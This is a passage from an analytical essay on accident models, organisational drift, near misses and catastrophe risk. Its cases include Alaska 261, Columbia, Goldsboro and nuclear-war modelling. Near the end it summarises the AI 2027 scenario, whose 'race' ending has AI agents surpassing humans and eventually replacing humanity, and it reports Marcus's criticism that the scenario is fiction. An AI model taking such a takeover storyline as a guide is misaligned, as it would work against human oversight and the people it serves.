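Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, offered a reason why such decisions tend to go in one direction. In his 1997 model, people have some freedom in how they do their work, within three limits. Past the first, the organisation loses too much money, and past the second, staff have more work than they can manage. The third is the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from the financial limit, and staff look for easier ways of doing it. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit, which is the hardest to see, and eventually a normal variation in somebody's behaviour takes it past that limit. *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, quotes his description of accidents in this position as "waiting for release".

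Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this movement *drift into failure* and illustrates it with Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed off California in January 2000. It crashed because a nut in the tail, which moved along a large screw to adjust the tailplane, had too little grease and its thread wore away. Two barriers protected the thread. Mechanics greased the screw at set intervals and measured the thread's wear at longer intervals.

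| | Greasing, flight hours | Wear check, flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early recommendation | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 9,550 |

The savings were immediate and easy to measure, since an aircraft in the hangar earns nothing. The changes also increased thread wear, which nobody tracked. Mechanics didn't have to record their measurements, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in them. Committees that included the regulator approved the changes. The wish to keep aircraft flying was therefore a common cause that weakened both barriers.

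Dekker describes the path as a series of small steps, but the table only partly supports him. The greasing interval had at least doubled by 1985. That year the airline also doubled its own wear-check interval from 2,500 hours to 5,000, passing the recommended 3,600 in a single step. Anyone comparing the new schedule with the original recommendation would have noticed immediately. Drift alone also would not have caused the accident. Investigators found no sign that mechanics had greased the screw adequately the last time it was due, so the thread may have gone over 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

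The longer intervals between wear checks still mattered. At the last check, in 1997, wear on the thread was exactly at the allowed limit, and the airline put the aircraft back into service after a second, more favourable measurement. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's interval, the aircraft would have had at least two more checks before the crash.

### Foam

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. The shuttle broke up and its crew of seven died.

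The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the decisions about foam with those about O-rings. The shuttle's specifications allowed no debris to hit it, just as they had allowed no gas to reach the rings. Foam may have come off on every flight. It came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near one of the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank, on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. After the first case, engineers decided that the design could cope. They treated later strikes as expected and called them "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA already had a budget for replacing damaged heat tiles, so it treated foam damage as a maintenance cost.

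In October 2002 a large piece from the ramp damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this event a lower status than earlier ones of its kind and put off the deadline for dealing with it, eventually until after Columbia's flight. They were also trying to launch a space station module by February 2004, and delays over other faults had used up the slack in the schedule. The pressure of cost and workload that Rasmussen described is plain here, and it had affected the safety staff too. The Rogers Commission had found that NASA's safety programme, extensive in the years of the moon landings, was ineffective by 1986. The Columbia board found that NASA had since cut its safety staff again to save money, and that those who remained depended on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

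Engineers who learned of the foam strike during the flight wanted military pictures of the wing. Managers stopped the request, and the engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. Like the Thiokol engineers, they had to prove danger when the normal rule was to prove safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduces emails in which managers asked the right question, whether the foam could have hit hard enough to cause a burn-through, but they did little to find the answer.

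A failed O-ring in a booster joint destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and a block of foam that struck the wing doomed Columbia in 2003. NASA redesigned the joint after the first accident, and no redesigned joint ever destroyed a shuttle. But the agency kept treating anomalies that shuttles had survived as proof of safety, which led to the second loss through a physically unrelated fault. Together, the accidents are especially clear evidence for examining organisational fragility as well as triggers.

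### What the comparison cannot show

Columbia is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she helped find its pattern in that accident. According to NASA's history, she largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accident with Challenger. Ride, who sat on both inquiries, was the first to remark on "echoes" of Challenger. According to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the board recognised early on that the loss was "probably not an anomalous, random event". None of this makes the parallel false, because the documents that classed foam as "in-family" exist regardless of who reads them.

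The comparison is also between two disasters, and it would be more useful to compare them with anomalies that NASA accepted and that stayed harmless. Every mission had many anomalies, and nobody has counted how many deserved their "acceptable" label. The board does note that NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked metal balls in a strut assembly. The schedule and culture were the same, but the link between those faults and losing a shuttle was clear. "NASA's culture" is therefore too broad an explanation, because the pattern of accepting anomalies affected faults whose danger was ambiguous.

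The final decisions before the Challenger and Columbia accidents differed more than the histories behind them. Thirty-four people discussed the cold before Challenger's launch in a single evening under strict procedure, while larger, more loosely organised groups discussed the foam strike on Columbia for days. Engineers had recorded growing concern about the O-rings, but the Columbia investigation board found no similar record for foam.

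The comparison does little to explain timing either. If the board is right, NASA was fragile throughout the 87 missions between the two losses. With a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, the probability of 87 safe flights in a row is 42 per cent. The board warned that without reform "the scene is set for another accident". The shuttles flew 22 more missions, all safely, before they retired in 2011. But even if the risk had stayed the same as in the first 113 flights, two of which ended in disaster, the probability of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three, so the safe flights are almost no evidence of whether the reforms worked.

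### Analyses that start from the controls

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung turned his ideas into a method of analysis called the *AcciMap*. Investigators draw six levels, from government down to equipment. At each they enter the decisions and conditions that helped to prepare the accident, then draw arrows to show how one level shaped another. They also look at whether information about the state of the work travelled back up. The Columbia board did not use the method, but its findings would fill such a map:

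| Level | Columbia |
|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | Congress and the White House accepted ambitious plans, then limited the money |
| Regulators and associations | No strong outside check; safety staff depended on the shuttle programme |
| Senior management | NASA's leaders cut safety staff and fixed the date for the station module |
| Technical and operational management | Managers classed foam as "in-family" and postponed the repair |
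| Physical processes and people's actions | Managers stopped the request for pictures |
| Equipment and surroundings | Foam came off the tank; launch cameras gave poor images |

A causal chain of the accident would contain only the last row of the map and perhaps the one above it. But analysts have a good deal of freedom in drawing the map, which is a weakness, because two teams might well produce different maps of the same accident. Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMaps between 2000 and 2015, and 15 did not describe how the map was built.

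Nancy Leveson, who dismissed the Swiss cheese model as a variant of the dominoes, developed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem. A thermostat controls a room by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off, and in STAMP managers, regulators and machines control hazards in a similar way. Each needs the means to act, feedback about what is happening, and a reasonably accurate model of the state of what it controls. Accidents happen when these controls fail to keep the system within its safety limits, which can happen even if no part breaks.

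Her accident method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), applies the model to a particular loss. Investigators identify the hazard and the limit the system should have stayed within. They diagram the control structure, from legislators to equipment. For each person or body, they ask what their responsibilities were, what they did, and why those actions seemed reasonable given what they believed. Then they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as missing feedback or conflicting goals.

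For Columbia, the limit was that no debris should damage the heat shield. The flight readiness review controlled this hazard by deciding whether a known fault should stop a launch. Its members believed foam was a maintenance matter. Their feedback was poor because camera images were blurred, nobody had tested what foam from the ramp would do to the front edge of a wing, and NASA had no systematic way of tracking trends. A CAST investigator would then ask why each of these gaps had lasted, and would trace them to the budget and the schedule.

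These methods lead to different recommendations from those of a causal chain, which are to stop the ramp shedding foam, strengthen the wing's front edge and photograph it in orbit. An analysis of the controls suggests taking the power to waive requirements away from people with a launch date to meet, having one person review all anomalies of one kind, and requiring managers to show that a flight is safe. These measures might have helped with O-rings in 1985 as well as foam in 2002, and perhaps with some third fault that had not yet destroyed a shuttle.

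Organisational changes are harder to verify than engineering fixes. Engineers can test whether a new ramp sheds foam, but people in a reorganised office may slowly return to their old ways. NASA made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended, and the Columbia board found that managers later undid them. It also found that the changes had made people more confident that the shuttle was safe.

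### Hindsight about organisations

An investigator who looks for organisational weaknesses after a disaster will find some, because every organisation has them. Researchers can overstate the importance of these weaknesses as easily as official investigators can. Senior visitors were on board the Deepwater Horizon oil rig hours before it blew out in 2010, and Hopkins later wrote that they had missed two opportunities to avoid the disaster. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, regard this as hindsight, because only someone who knew about the blowout could tell which of the many things on the rig the visitors should have asked about.

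To tell a dangerous weakness from a common one, investigators also need to study organisations that had no disaster. Suppose that 30 per cent of organisations in an industry have a certain weakness, and that it raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. Investigators would find it in 68 per cent of the organisations that had disasters, but they would need to compare that figure with the 30 per cent across the industry to see that the weakness was linked to higher risk. Even though it makes disaster five times as likely, 99 per cent of the organisations that have it would go ten years without one.

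Accounts of drift are especially prone to this problem. Dekker writes that early changes to the maintenance of the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, "set the system on its course to drift". An airline changes many maintenance intervals over three decades, but the story contains only those for the part that broke, so in hindsight every longer interval looks like a step towards the crash in 2000. The story even includes a step the other way, when the manufacturer learned after a year of flights that threads were wearing faster than predicted and introduced the wear check. Rasmussen's phrase "waiting for release" shares the false determinism of the domino picture, since it makes the accident sound certain and leaves only the date open. A story of drift can likewise give the false impression that an organisation had to produce a crash.

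Rasmussen's model doesn't require this reading. Pressure towards a limit makes crossing it more likely, but regulators, engineers and frightening near misses also push work back from it. Case studies of disasters cannot show which of these is stronger, because that is a question about rates.

### Do organisational measures predict accidents?

A better test measures organisations first and counts accidents afterwards. Most studies of this kind use questionnaires to measure *safety climate*, employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls it a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies and found that workers' safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest relationship with safe behaviour, closely followed by safety climate.

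Many of those studies, however, measured safety climate after the injuries had happened, and an employee who has just seen a colleague break an arm may well think less of the company's safety policies. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore analysed the two orders separately. When researchers measured the climate of a group or organisation first and counted injuries afterwards, the average correlation across 11 samples was −0.24, so a better climate went with fewer injuries. When the injuries came first, it was −0.29 across 10 samples.

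Safety climate and injuries probably affect each other, but the data hardly show which effect is stronger. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. Before correction for unreliable questionnaires, however, their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap almost completely, running from −0.37 to −0.07 for climate as a predictor of later injuries and from −0.41 to −0.10 for injuries as a predictor of later climate. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the reverse order, with −0.33 for climate first and −0.22 for injuries first, though it mixed group-level and individual measures. If both effects are real, interviews after a disaster will make an organisation's culture look worse than the same questions would have done a month before.

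A correlation of −0.24 is useful but weak. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the workplaces in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for injuries, against 50 per cent by chance. The relationship varies a lot between settings, and in some it may be absent. It was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because a workplace's climate can change in that time. Underreporting complicates these findings, since a US audit that Beus and colleagues cite suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported.

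The larger difficulty is that most of these injuries were minor. Of the 11 samples in which climate was measured first, only two were limited to injuries serious enough that US employers must record them. Those two covered 50 cases in total and gave a correlation of −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. We can't infer from these results how well a questionnaire would predict an explosion.

A low injury count is poor evidence that an organisation could contain a large failure, and it may even mislead. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which the rates of incidents and deaths had a correlation of −0.82, so fewer reported incidents went with more deaths. They report a similar finding for airlines. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people after six years that were supposedly free of injuries. One plausible explanation is that workplaces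 where people report little also learn little. Opposite trends in the two rates over fifteen years could also produce a strong correlation. Minor accidents are unlikely to protect anyone from major ones.

Of the parts of safety climate that Beus and colleagues examined, employees' belief in management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. This finding does fit the accounts of Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen. Dekker and Pitzer likewise cite research that ranked support from senior managers among the most effective safety measures and found that written policies and incident investigations achieved little.

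### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades without a disaster, which needs explaining if ordinary pressures carry organisations towards one. Researchers call them *high-reliability organisations*, and nuclear submarines are a standard example. Studies summarised by Shaba have found that their members constantly look for small deviations and treat them as possible signs of something worse, rather than normalising them. The studies also found that people can report mistakes without fear of punishment, and that in an emergency decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

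Shaba's counter-example is again the Deepwater Horizon. With the rig in flames, an engineer stood beside the switch that would disconnect it from the well but said he needed permission. People on the bridge then argued about whose permission counted until the rig manager shouted his approval. On a nuclear submarine, if the research is right, someone in that position would already have had the authority.

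This is a fair answer to the claim that drift always ends in disaster, but it is weaker as a guide for other organisations. Researchers choose these organisations for their near-perfect records and then look for what they share, just as accident investigators choose failures. Without similar studies of organisations that failed, nobody knows how many had the same traits. Before Challenger, NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times without losing a crew, and it had a famous engineering culture and several layers of formal review. A visiting researcher could easily have admired it.

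The traits are also easier to recognise afterwards. Deference to expertise, for example, helps only if people know who the expert is. Columbia's managers deferred to an expert on heat tiles who thought the foam had done no serious harm, but the board found that he lacked the knowledge to judge damage to the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material.

A convincing test would score many organisations for these traits and then record which ones had disasters. At the invented rates used above, researchers who followed 100 weak and 100 sound organisations for ten years could expect one disaster in the weak group and 0.2 in the sound group, far too few to tell the groups apart.

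## Near misses: separating luck from sound safeguards

Most organisations have too few disasters of their own to learn much from them. Near misses are far more common and could provide the missing evidence, but people can interpret the same near miss either as proof that the safeguards work or as a disaster that luck prevented.

### Two readings of one event

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz discuss the difficulty of interpreting near misses in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), an article about how organisations learn from very few events. Aircraft seldom collide, so an airline has more experience to learn from if it also studies the much more frequent near misses. But each collision a pilot avoids shows both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it.

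Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what stopped the sequence. When a man slipped beside the rollers at the packaging plant, the guard was off, and he avoided them only because he fell the other way. The fender at the Key Bridge worked as designed when it stopped the *Blue Nagoya* in 1980. That near miss was good evidence about ships of that size, but it was no evidence about a ship with ten times the displacement.

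It also matters how many barriers had already failed. Take the organisation with three barriers again, whose barriers each fail half the time when it is degraded. Suppose a trigger gets past the first two barriers and the third one stops it. Two failures on one occasion would be so unusual in a healthy organisation that this one is almost certainly degraded. If it stays in the same state, the risk at the next trigger depends on how much a manager has learned about this one:

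| What the manager knows | Chance that the organisation is degraded | Chance that the next trigger ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened yet | 5% | 1 in 160 |
| A trigger occurred and did no harm | 4.4% | 1 in 182 |
| A trigger occurred and only the third barrier held | 98.5% | 1 in 8 |

Each manager's revision is correct given what that manager knows. The two failures are strong evidence of danger and outweigh the weak evidence of safety from the harmless outcome. If an incident form records only the outcome, its readers will be slightly reassured by an event that should alarm them.

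### How people judge a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people respond to near misses, which they define as events where chance helped to avert failure. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. This outcome bias persisted even though the description made the luck plain.

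In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on through dangerous weather or wait. Everyone received data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley showed only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that near misses make people feel safer even when the risk they calculate is unchanged.

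People who already have reliable odds are mistaken to feel safer after a harmless outcome. Managers outside a laboratory seldom have such odds, so they can reasonably take some comfort from one, though in the example above it lowered the estimated risk only from 1 in 160 to 1 in 182. The experiment is a clean test of bias partly because it removes the uncertainty that managers normally face.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on what people notice about the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people responded to hazards such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. NASA's engineers mostly took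 the first view of foam strikes, which is consistent with the normalisation of deviance. A report on a near miss can encourage the second view by describing the harm that nearly followed, but people will soon stop reading such reports if they do this for every trivial event.

### From near misses to a yearly risk

Suppose that a plant has had six near misses in 30 years and no accident, and that each near miss had a 5 per cent chance of becoming an accident. The expected number of accidents is $6 \times 0.05 = 0.3$ in 30 years, or about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of going 30 years without an accident is

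$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

This plant would therefore probably have a spotless record, although a 1 per cent yearly risk would be alarming for anything that could kill a town's population.

The six comes from the plant's files. The 5 per cent is somebody's estimate of how often the same near miss would have ended badly if it could be repeated, and no file contains that. The result is directly proportional to it:

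| Assumed chance that each near miss became an accident | Yearly risk | Chance that all six ended harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 5% | 1% | 74% |
| 20% | 4% | 26% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.6% |

The clean record makes 50 per cent hard to believe, but it gives almost no help in choosing between 0.5 and 5 per cent, which imply a tenfold difference in risk. The count of near misses may also be wrong. If the staff reported only half of them, the yearly risk is 2 per cent, and a campaign to improve reporting will make the plant look more dangerous even though the plant itself has not changed.

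The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a model to replace part of the guesswork. Its accident sequence precursor programme, which began in 1979, reviews events at American nuclear plants. Analysts take a probabilistic model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed during the event as failed, and leave the rest at its usual failure rates. They calculate the chance that the event would have led to reactor core damage. They call an event a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

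This lets critics inspect the estimate and dispute, for example, a particular pump's failure rate. But the estimate is only as good as the model's treatment of common causes. Suppose an analyst knows that two barriers have failed in the three-barrier organisation. If the analyst still uses the third barrier's average failure rate, the estimated chance of disaster is 3.45 per cent. The correct figure is about 50 per cent, because the two failures mean the organisation is almost certainly degraded.

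### A model of war by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attempted a similar estimate for an accident that has never happened. In an inadvertent nuclear war, one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. The figures here come from their June 2013 preprint.

In the American warning system, a signal from one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, prompts the system's operators to hold a first conference. If a second kind, such as radar, confirms the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a missile attack conference, at which the president decides whether to launch. Each year from 1977 to 1983, 43 to 255 alarms led to a first conference, and either none or two led to a threat assessment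 conference. The United States is not known to have ever held a missile attack conference.

Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works in much the same way, and combine the routes to war in a fault tree, a diagram showing which conditions must occur together. When relations are calm, the yearly rate of war is the rate of second-stage alarms, times the chance that one reaches the leaders, times the chance that they launch. In a crisis, a single first-stage alarm may be enough if nobody resolves it in the time available, which can be close to zero for a missile fired from a nearby submarine. Their most likely value for the yearly chance of a crisis is 2 per cent, based on counting only the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years.

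Many of these inputs are uncertain, so they drew values from a range for each and ran the calculation 10,000 times. The average risk of war was 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a factor of 350. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowers the average to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

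The weakest input is the chance that leaders who received a convincing false alarm would launch. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every value of this chance, $p$, from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update it on past cases. If leaders have faced such an alarm $n$ times and never launched, the resulting distribution is

$$f(p) = (n+1)(1-p)^n,$$

with an average of $1/(n+2)$. For calm times $n$ is 1. In 1995 Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. The average chance of a launch is therefore one in three. For a crisis they found no applicable case, so the average is one in two.

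These figures depend more on the starting assumption than on anything leaders have done. Assuming that leaders in calm times would launch on 1 false alarm in 100 would make the average calm-time risk about 33 times lower, and the 1995 incident could not settle which assumption is right. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

The model also uses the same formula to estimate how often a second-stage alarm would reach the leaders, with $n$ as the number of such alarms so far. If false alarms had been rarer, $n$ would be smaller and the model would treat each alarm as more dangerous, which would cancel part of the benefit of having fewer false alarms. This is reasonable as an inference from evidence, because fewer harmless alarms give less reason to think alarms are harmless, but it is less convincing as a description of how a warning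 centre behaves.

The absence of war only slightly narrows the range of estimates for the annual probability of inadvertent war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, are evidence against a best estimate above about 8 per cent. If the probability were 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without such a war would be 47 per cent. At 0.02 per cent a year, it would be over 99 per cent.

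The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and could convince each other they had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If both secretly took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. The doubtful launch probabilities multiply the risk both before and after each change, so errors in them partly cancel out when the two are compared. Barrett and colleagues advise giving ranges and trends more weight than particular values.

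### The bombs at Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a US Air Force B-52 was returning to its base at Goldsboro, North Carolina, with a fuel leak in its right wing. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air in case of a surprise Soviet attack, and carried two 3.8-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. The pilots lost control and the crew abandoned the aircraft. Three of the eight crew members died. The bomber broke up and both bombs fell out.

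*Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961) records that neither bomb detonated. Investigators recovered most of the parts and worked out how far each bomb had gone through its firing sequence:

| Step | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins and arming rods come out | Yes | Yes |
| Low-voltage battery starts | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opens | Yes | No |
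| Timer runs its full 42 seconds | Yes | No, 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery starts | Yes | No |
| Arm/safe switch connects the firing circuit | No | No |
| Firing unit charges | No | No |
| Contacts in the nose close on impact | Yes | Yes |

The crew were supposed to pull out the safety pins with a cord from the cockpit, and only before an intended attack, but the twisting of the aircraft pulled them out. Bomb 1 then behaved much as if somebody had dropped it on purpose, until the current reached the arm/safe switch, which was set to "safe".

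When the disposal team dug the second bomb's switch out of the mud, it read "arm" because the impact had turned the indicator and broken the contacts. The battery needed to fire the bomb had never started, so the bomb could not have exploded even if the switch had been properly armed.

### How close was bomb 1?

Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety engineering of American warheads, reviewed the accident in 1969. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that he counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. One was not effective in the air and the break-up disabled two, which left only the switch. It is more accurate to say that two safeguards out of three failed than three out of four, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) does, because the one that was not effective in the air could never have helped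 a bomb in flight.

Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, answers "Not at all" to the question of how close the bomb came to detonating. To arm and drop a bomb, the crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps from two separate positions in the aircraft. The switch needed a particular voltage from the aircraft for a particular time, and the bomb's own batteries could not turn it. He also counts three switches between bomb 1's high-voltage battery and an explosion, whereas Jones counts one.

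The 19 steps protect against a careless or rebellious crew, but the crew had nothing to do with what happened to bomb 1. Maggelet's switches were also not all independent. If the arm/safe switch had been armed, current through it would have closed the rotary safing switch, so counting the two as separate barriers overstates the protection. Another of Maggelet's switches is the "trajectory arm". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) uses "trajectory arming" for the step in which the timer starts the high-voltage battery, and in bomb 1 that step was complete.

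Maggelet's point about the voltage is much stronger. Something had to send 28 volts down the right wire, and as far as anyone knows nothing did. But Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a Sandia engineer who mentions some thirty incidents in which arming switches of this type had moved to "arm" by accident. Maggelet accepts that there were about three dozen, mostly from damaged connectors and crew errors, but replies that the firing unit did not charge in any of them. That is true, but those bombs were not falling with their timers running and batteries live. A 1987 Sandia review concluded that bomb 1 would have detonated if its switch had moved before the aircraft broke up.

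Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during the aircraft's break-up could have armed the switch, and a second accident gives him some support. A few weeks later, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying Mark 39s with an improved switch that was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery from starting. The battery in one bomb started anyway, and investigators suspected that a random short circuit on impact had bypassed the switch. The accident shows that wreckage can connect wires in ways the designers did not intend, although starting a battery is not the same as arming a bomb, and those bombs did not explode either.

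Another Sandia engineer in Wellerstein's account remarks that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others that every switch operated but one. Both statements are accurate. The arm/safe switch prevented a detonation that nobody had ordered, as it was meant to, but it was the last barrier left on a bomb of nearly four megatons, and its designers had not made it proof against stray current. The two sides disagree about the chance that such a current would reach the switch. Nobody has measured that chance, which corresponds to the 5 per cent in the worked example.

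The practical response did not depend on settling the number. A modification that replaced the switch had been approved in January 1960, but neither Goldsboro bomb had received it. The investigators urged the Air Force to hurry, and it withdrew the unmodified Mark 39s from service until technicians had modified them. The alert flights, however, ended only after a B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968, seven years after Goldsboro.

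### Luck in the nuclear record

Before the accident, a 1958 briefing for President Eisenhower described the probability of an accidental detonation of a bomb of this type as "extremely remote", approaching zero. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that an explosion in North Carolina had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". By the mid-1970s, according to the National Security Archive, specialists at Sandia could not show how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident, and senior officials settled for further studies because no accidental detonation had occurred. Dillon and Tinsley's participants reasoned similarly, with less at stake.

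Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the good safety record of US nuclear weapons hides a long series of close calls, and that organisations are bad at remembering them. For example, a 1988 official history by Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, stated that its alert flights had been without incident until 1966. It omitted the 1961 accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up in flight.

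Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials tend to credit control for the absence of a nuclear explosion, when in some cases control had failed or had nothing to do with the outcome. People who leave luck out of the history will overestimate how well they can manage the next crisis.

Maggelet takes the opposite view, that the safety features were "well designed, tested, and robust" in every accident. The best evidence for this may be the number of accidents, because so many without a nuclear explosion would be hard to explain if the safeguards did nothing. A study commissioned by Sandia found that at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been involved in significant incidents between 1950 and March 1968. None produced an accidental nuclear explosion. If the incidents were independent, the average chance of an explosion is unlikely to have been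 above about 1 in 400 per weapon.

However, an average can mask a few very dangerous cases. Most of the weapons in such a count may have been in no danger of a nuclear explosion, and a single event with a 1 in 10 chance of one would barely affect the total. The large number therefore supports Maggelet's claim about safeguards in general but does not change the assessment of how dangerous Goldsboro was.

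Sagan and Pelopidas are also easier to agree with if a likely outcome can still be lucky. Bomb 1 may well have been more likely to land harmlessly than to explode, perhaps much more likely, but that does not show that anyone had arranged those odds. Its safe landing was still partly luck, because it depended on where loose wires happened to touch, which neither the crew nor the designers controlled.

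After 1968 the United States adopted a stricter standard, under which the yearly risk of an accidental detonation across an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons should be no greater than one in a million. By the statistical test that Barrett and colleagues apply to the absence of war, confirming this from the safety record would take about three million years without a detonation. The evidence therefore has to come from tests that burn, crush and short-circuit the components.

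## Scenarios of future catastrophe: single stories, branching paths and vulnerabilities

People who study future catastrophes also write causal chains, but each step is a forecast that cannot be checked against physical evidence, as an investigator could do after an accident. Each added step gives the story another way to be wrong, yet readers often find the longer story easier to believe.

### Why detail persuades

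In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the year ahead. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off in the same year. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any year with both events is also a year with a break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

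Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an invasion is 2 per cent, the chance of a break after an invasion is 50 per cent, and the chance of a break without one is 1 per cent. The probability of both events is then 1 per cent (0.02 × 0.5). The probability of a break is about 2 per cent, because it can also happen without an invasion. A reader who pictures tanks in Warsaw has a good reason for the break in mind, so 50 per cent feels like the probability of the whole story, and the reader overlooks the 2 per cent chance of the invasion itself.

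The experiment doesn't show which group's estimates were further from the truth. Each forecaster judged only one of the two scenarios, so those who read only about a break may have thought of too few ways it could happen and guessed too low. A detailed story can remind people of a route they had overlooked and then lead them to give it too much weight.

Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect without any extra steps. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that people rated a candidate's chances higher if they had imagined him winning, although they had learned nothing new about the voters. Readers of a long scenario do the same kind of imagining over many pages.

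### One future in detail

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes how AI might develop over a few years, first in blocks of several months and then month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each better than the last at AI research, while China tries to catch up. By the end of 2027 the agents surpass humans at everything. The scenario has a "slowdown" ending, in which things go better, and a "race" ending, in which development continues and AI eventually replaces humanity.

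Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time through to the end, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario isn't a recommendation. It calls the scenario one of many possible futures and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. It argues that the detail is useful because it exposes connections that a vague forecast would miss and lets people check years later who was right. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, since that part mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, it says progress could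 plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario a work of fiction. His main complaint is that it makes one path vivid without weighing any others or estimating how likely they are. He compares its appeal to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

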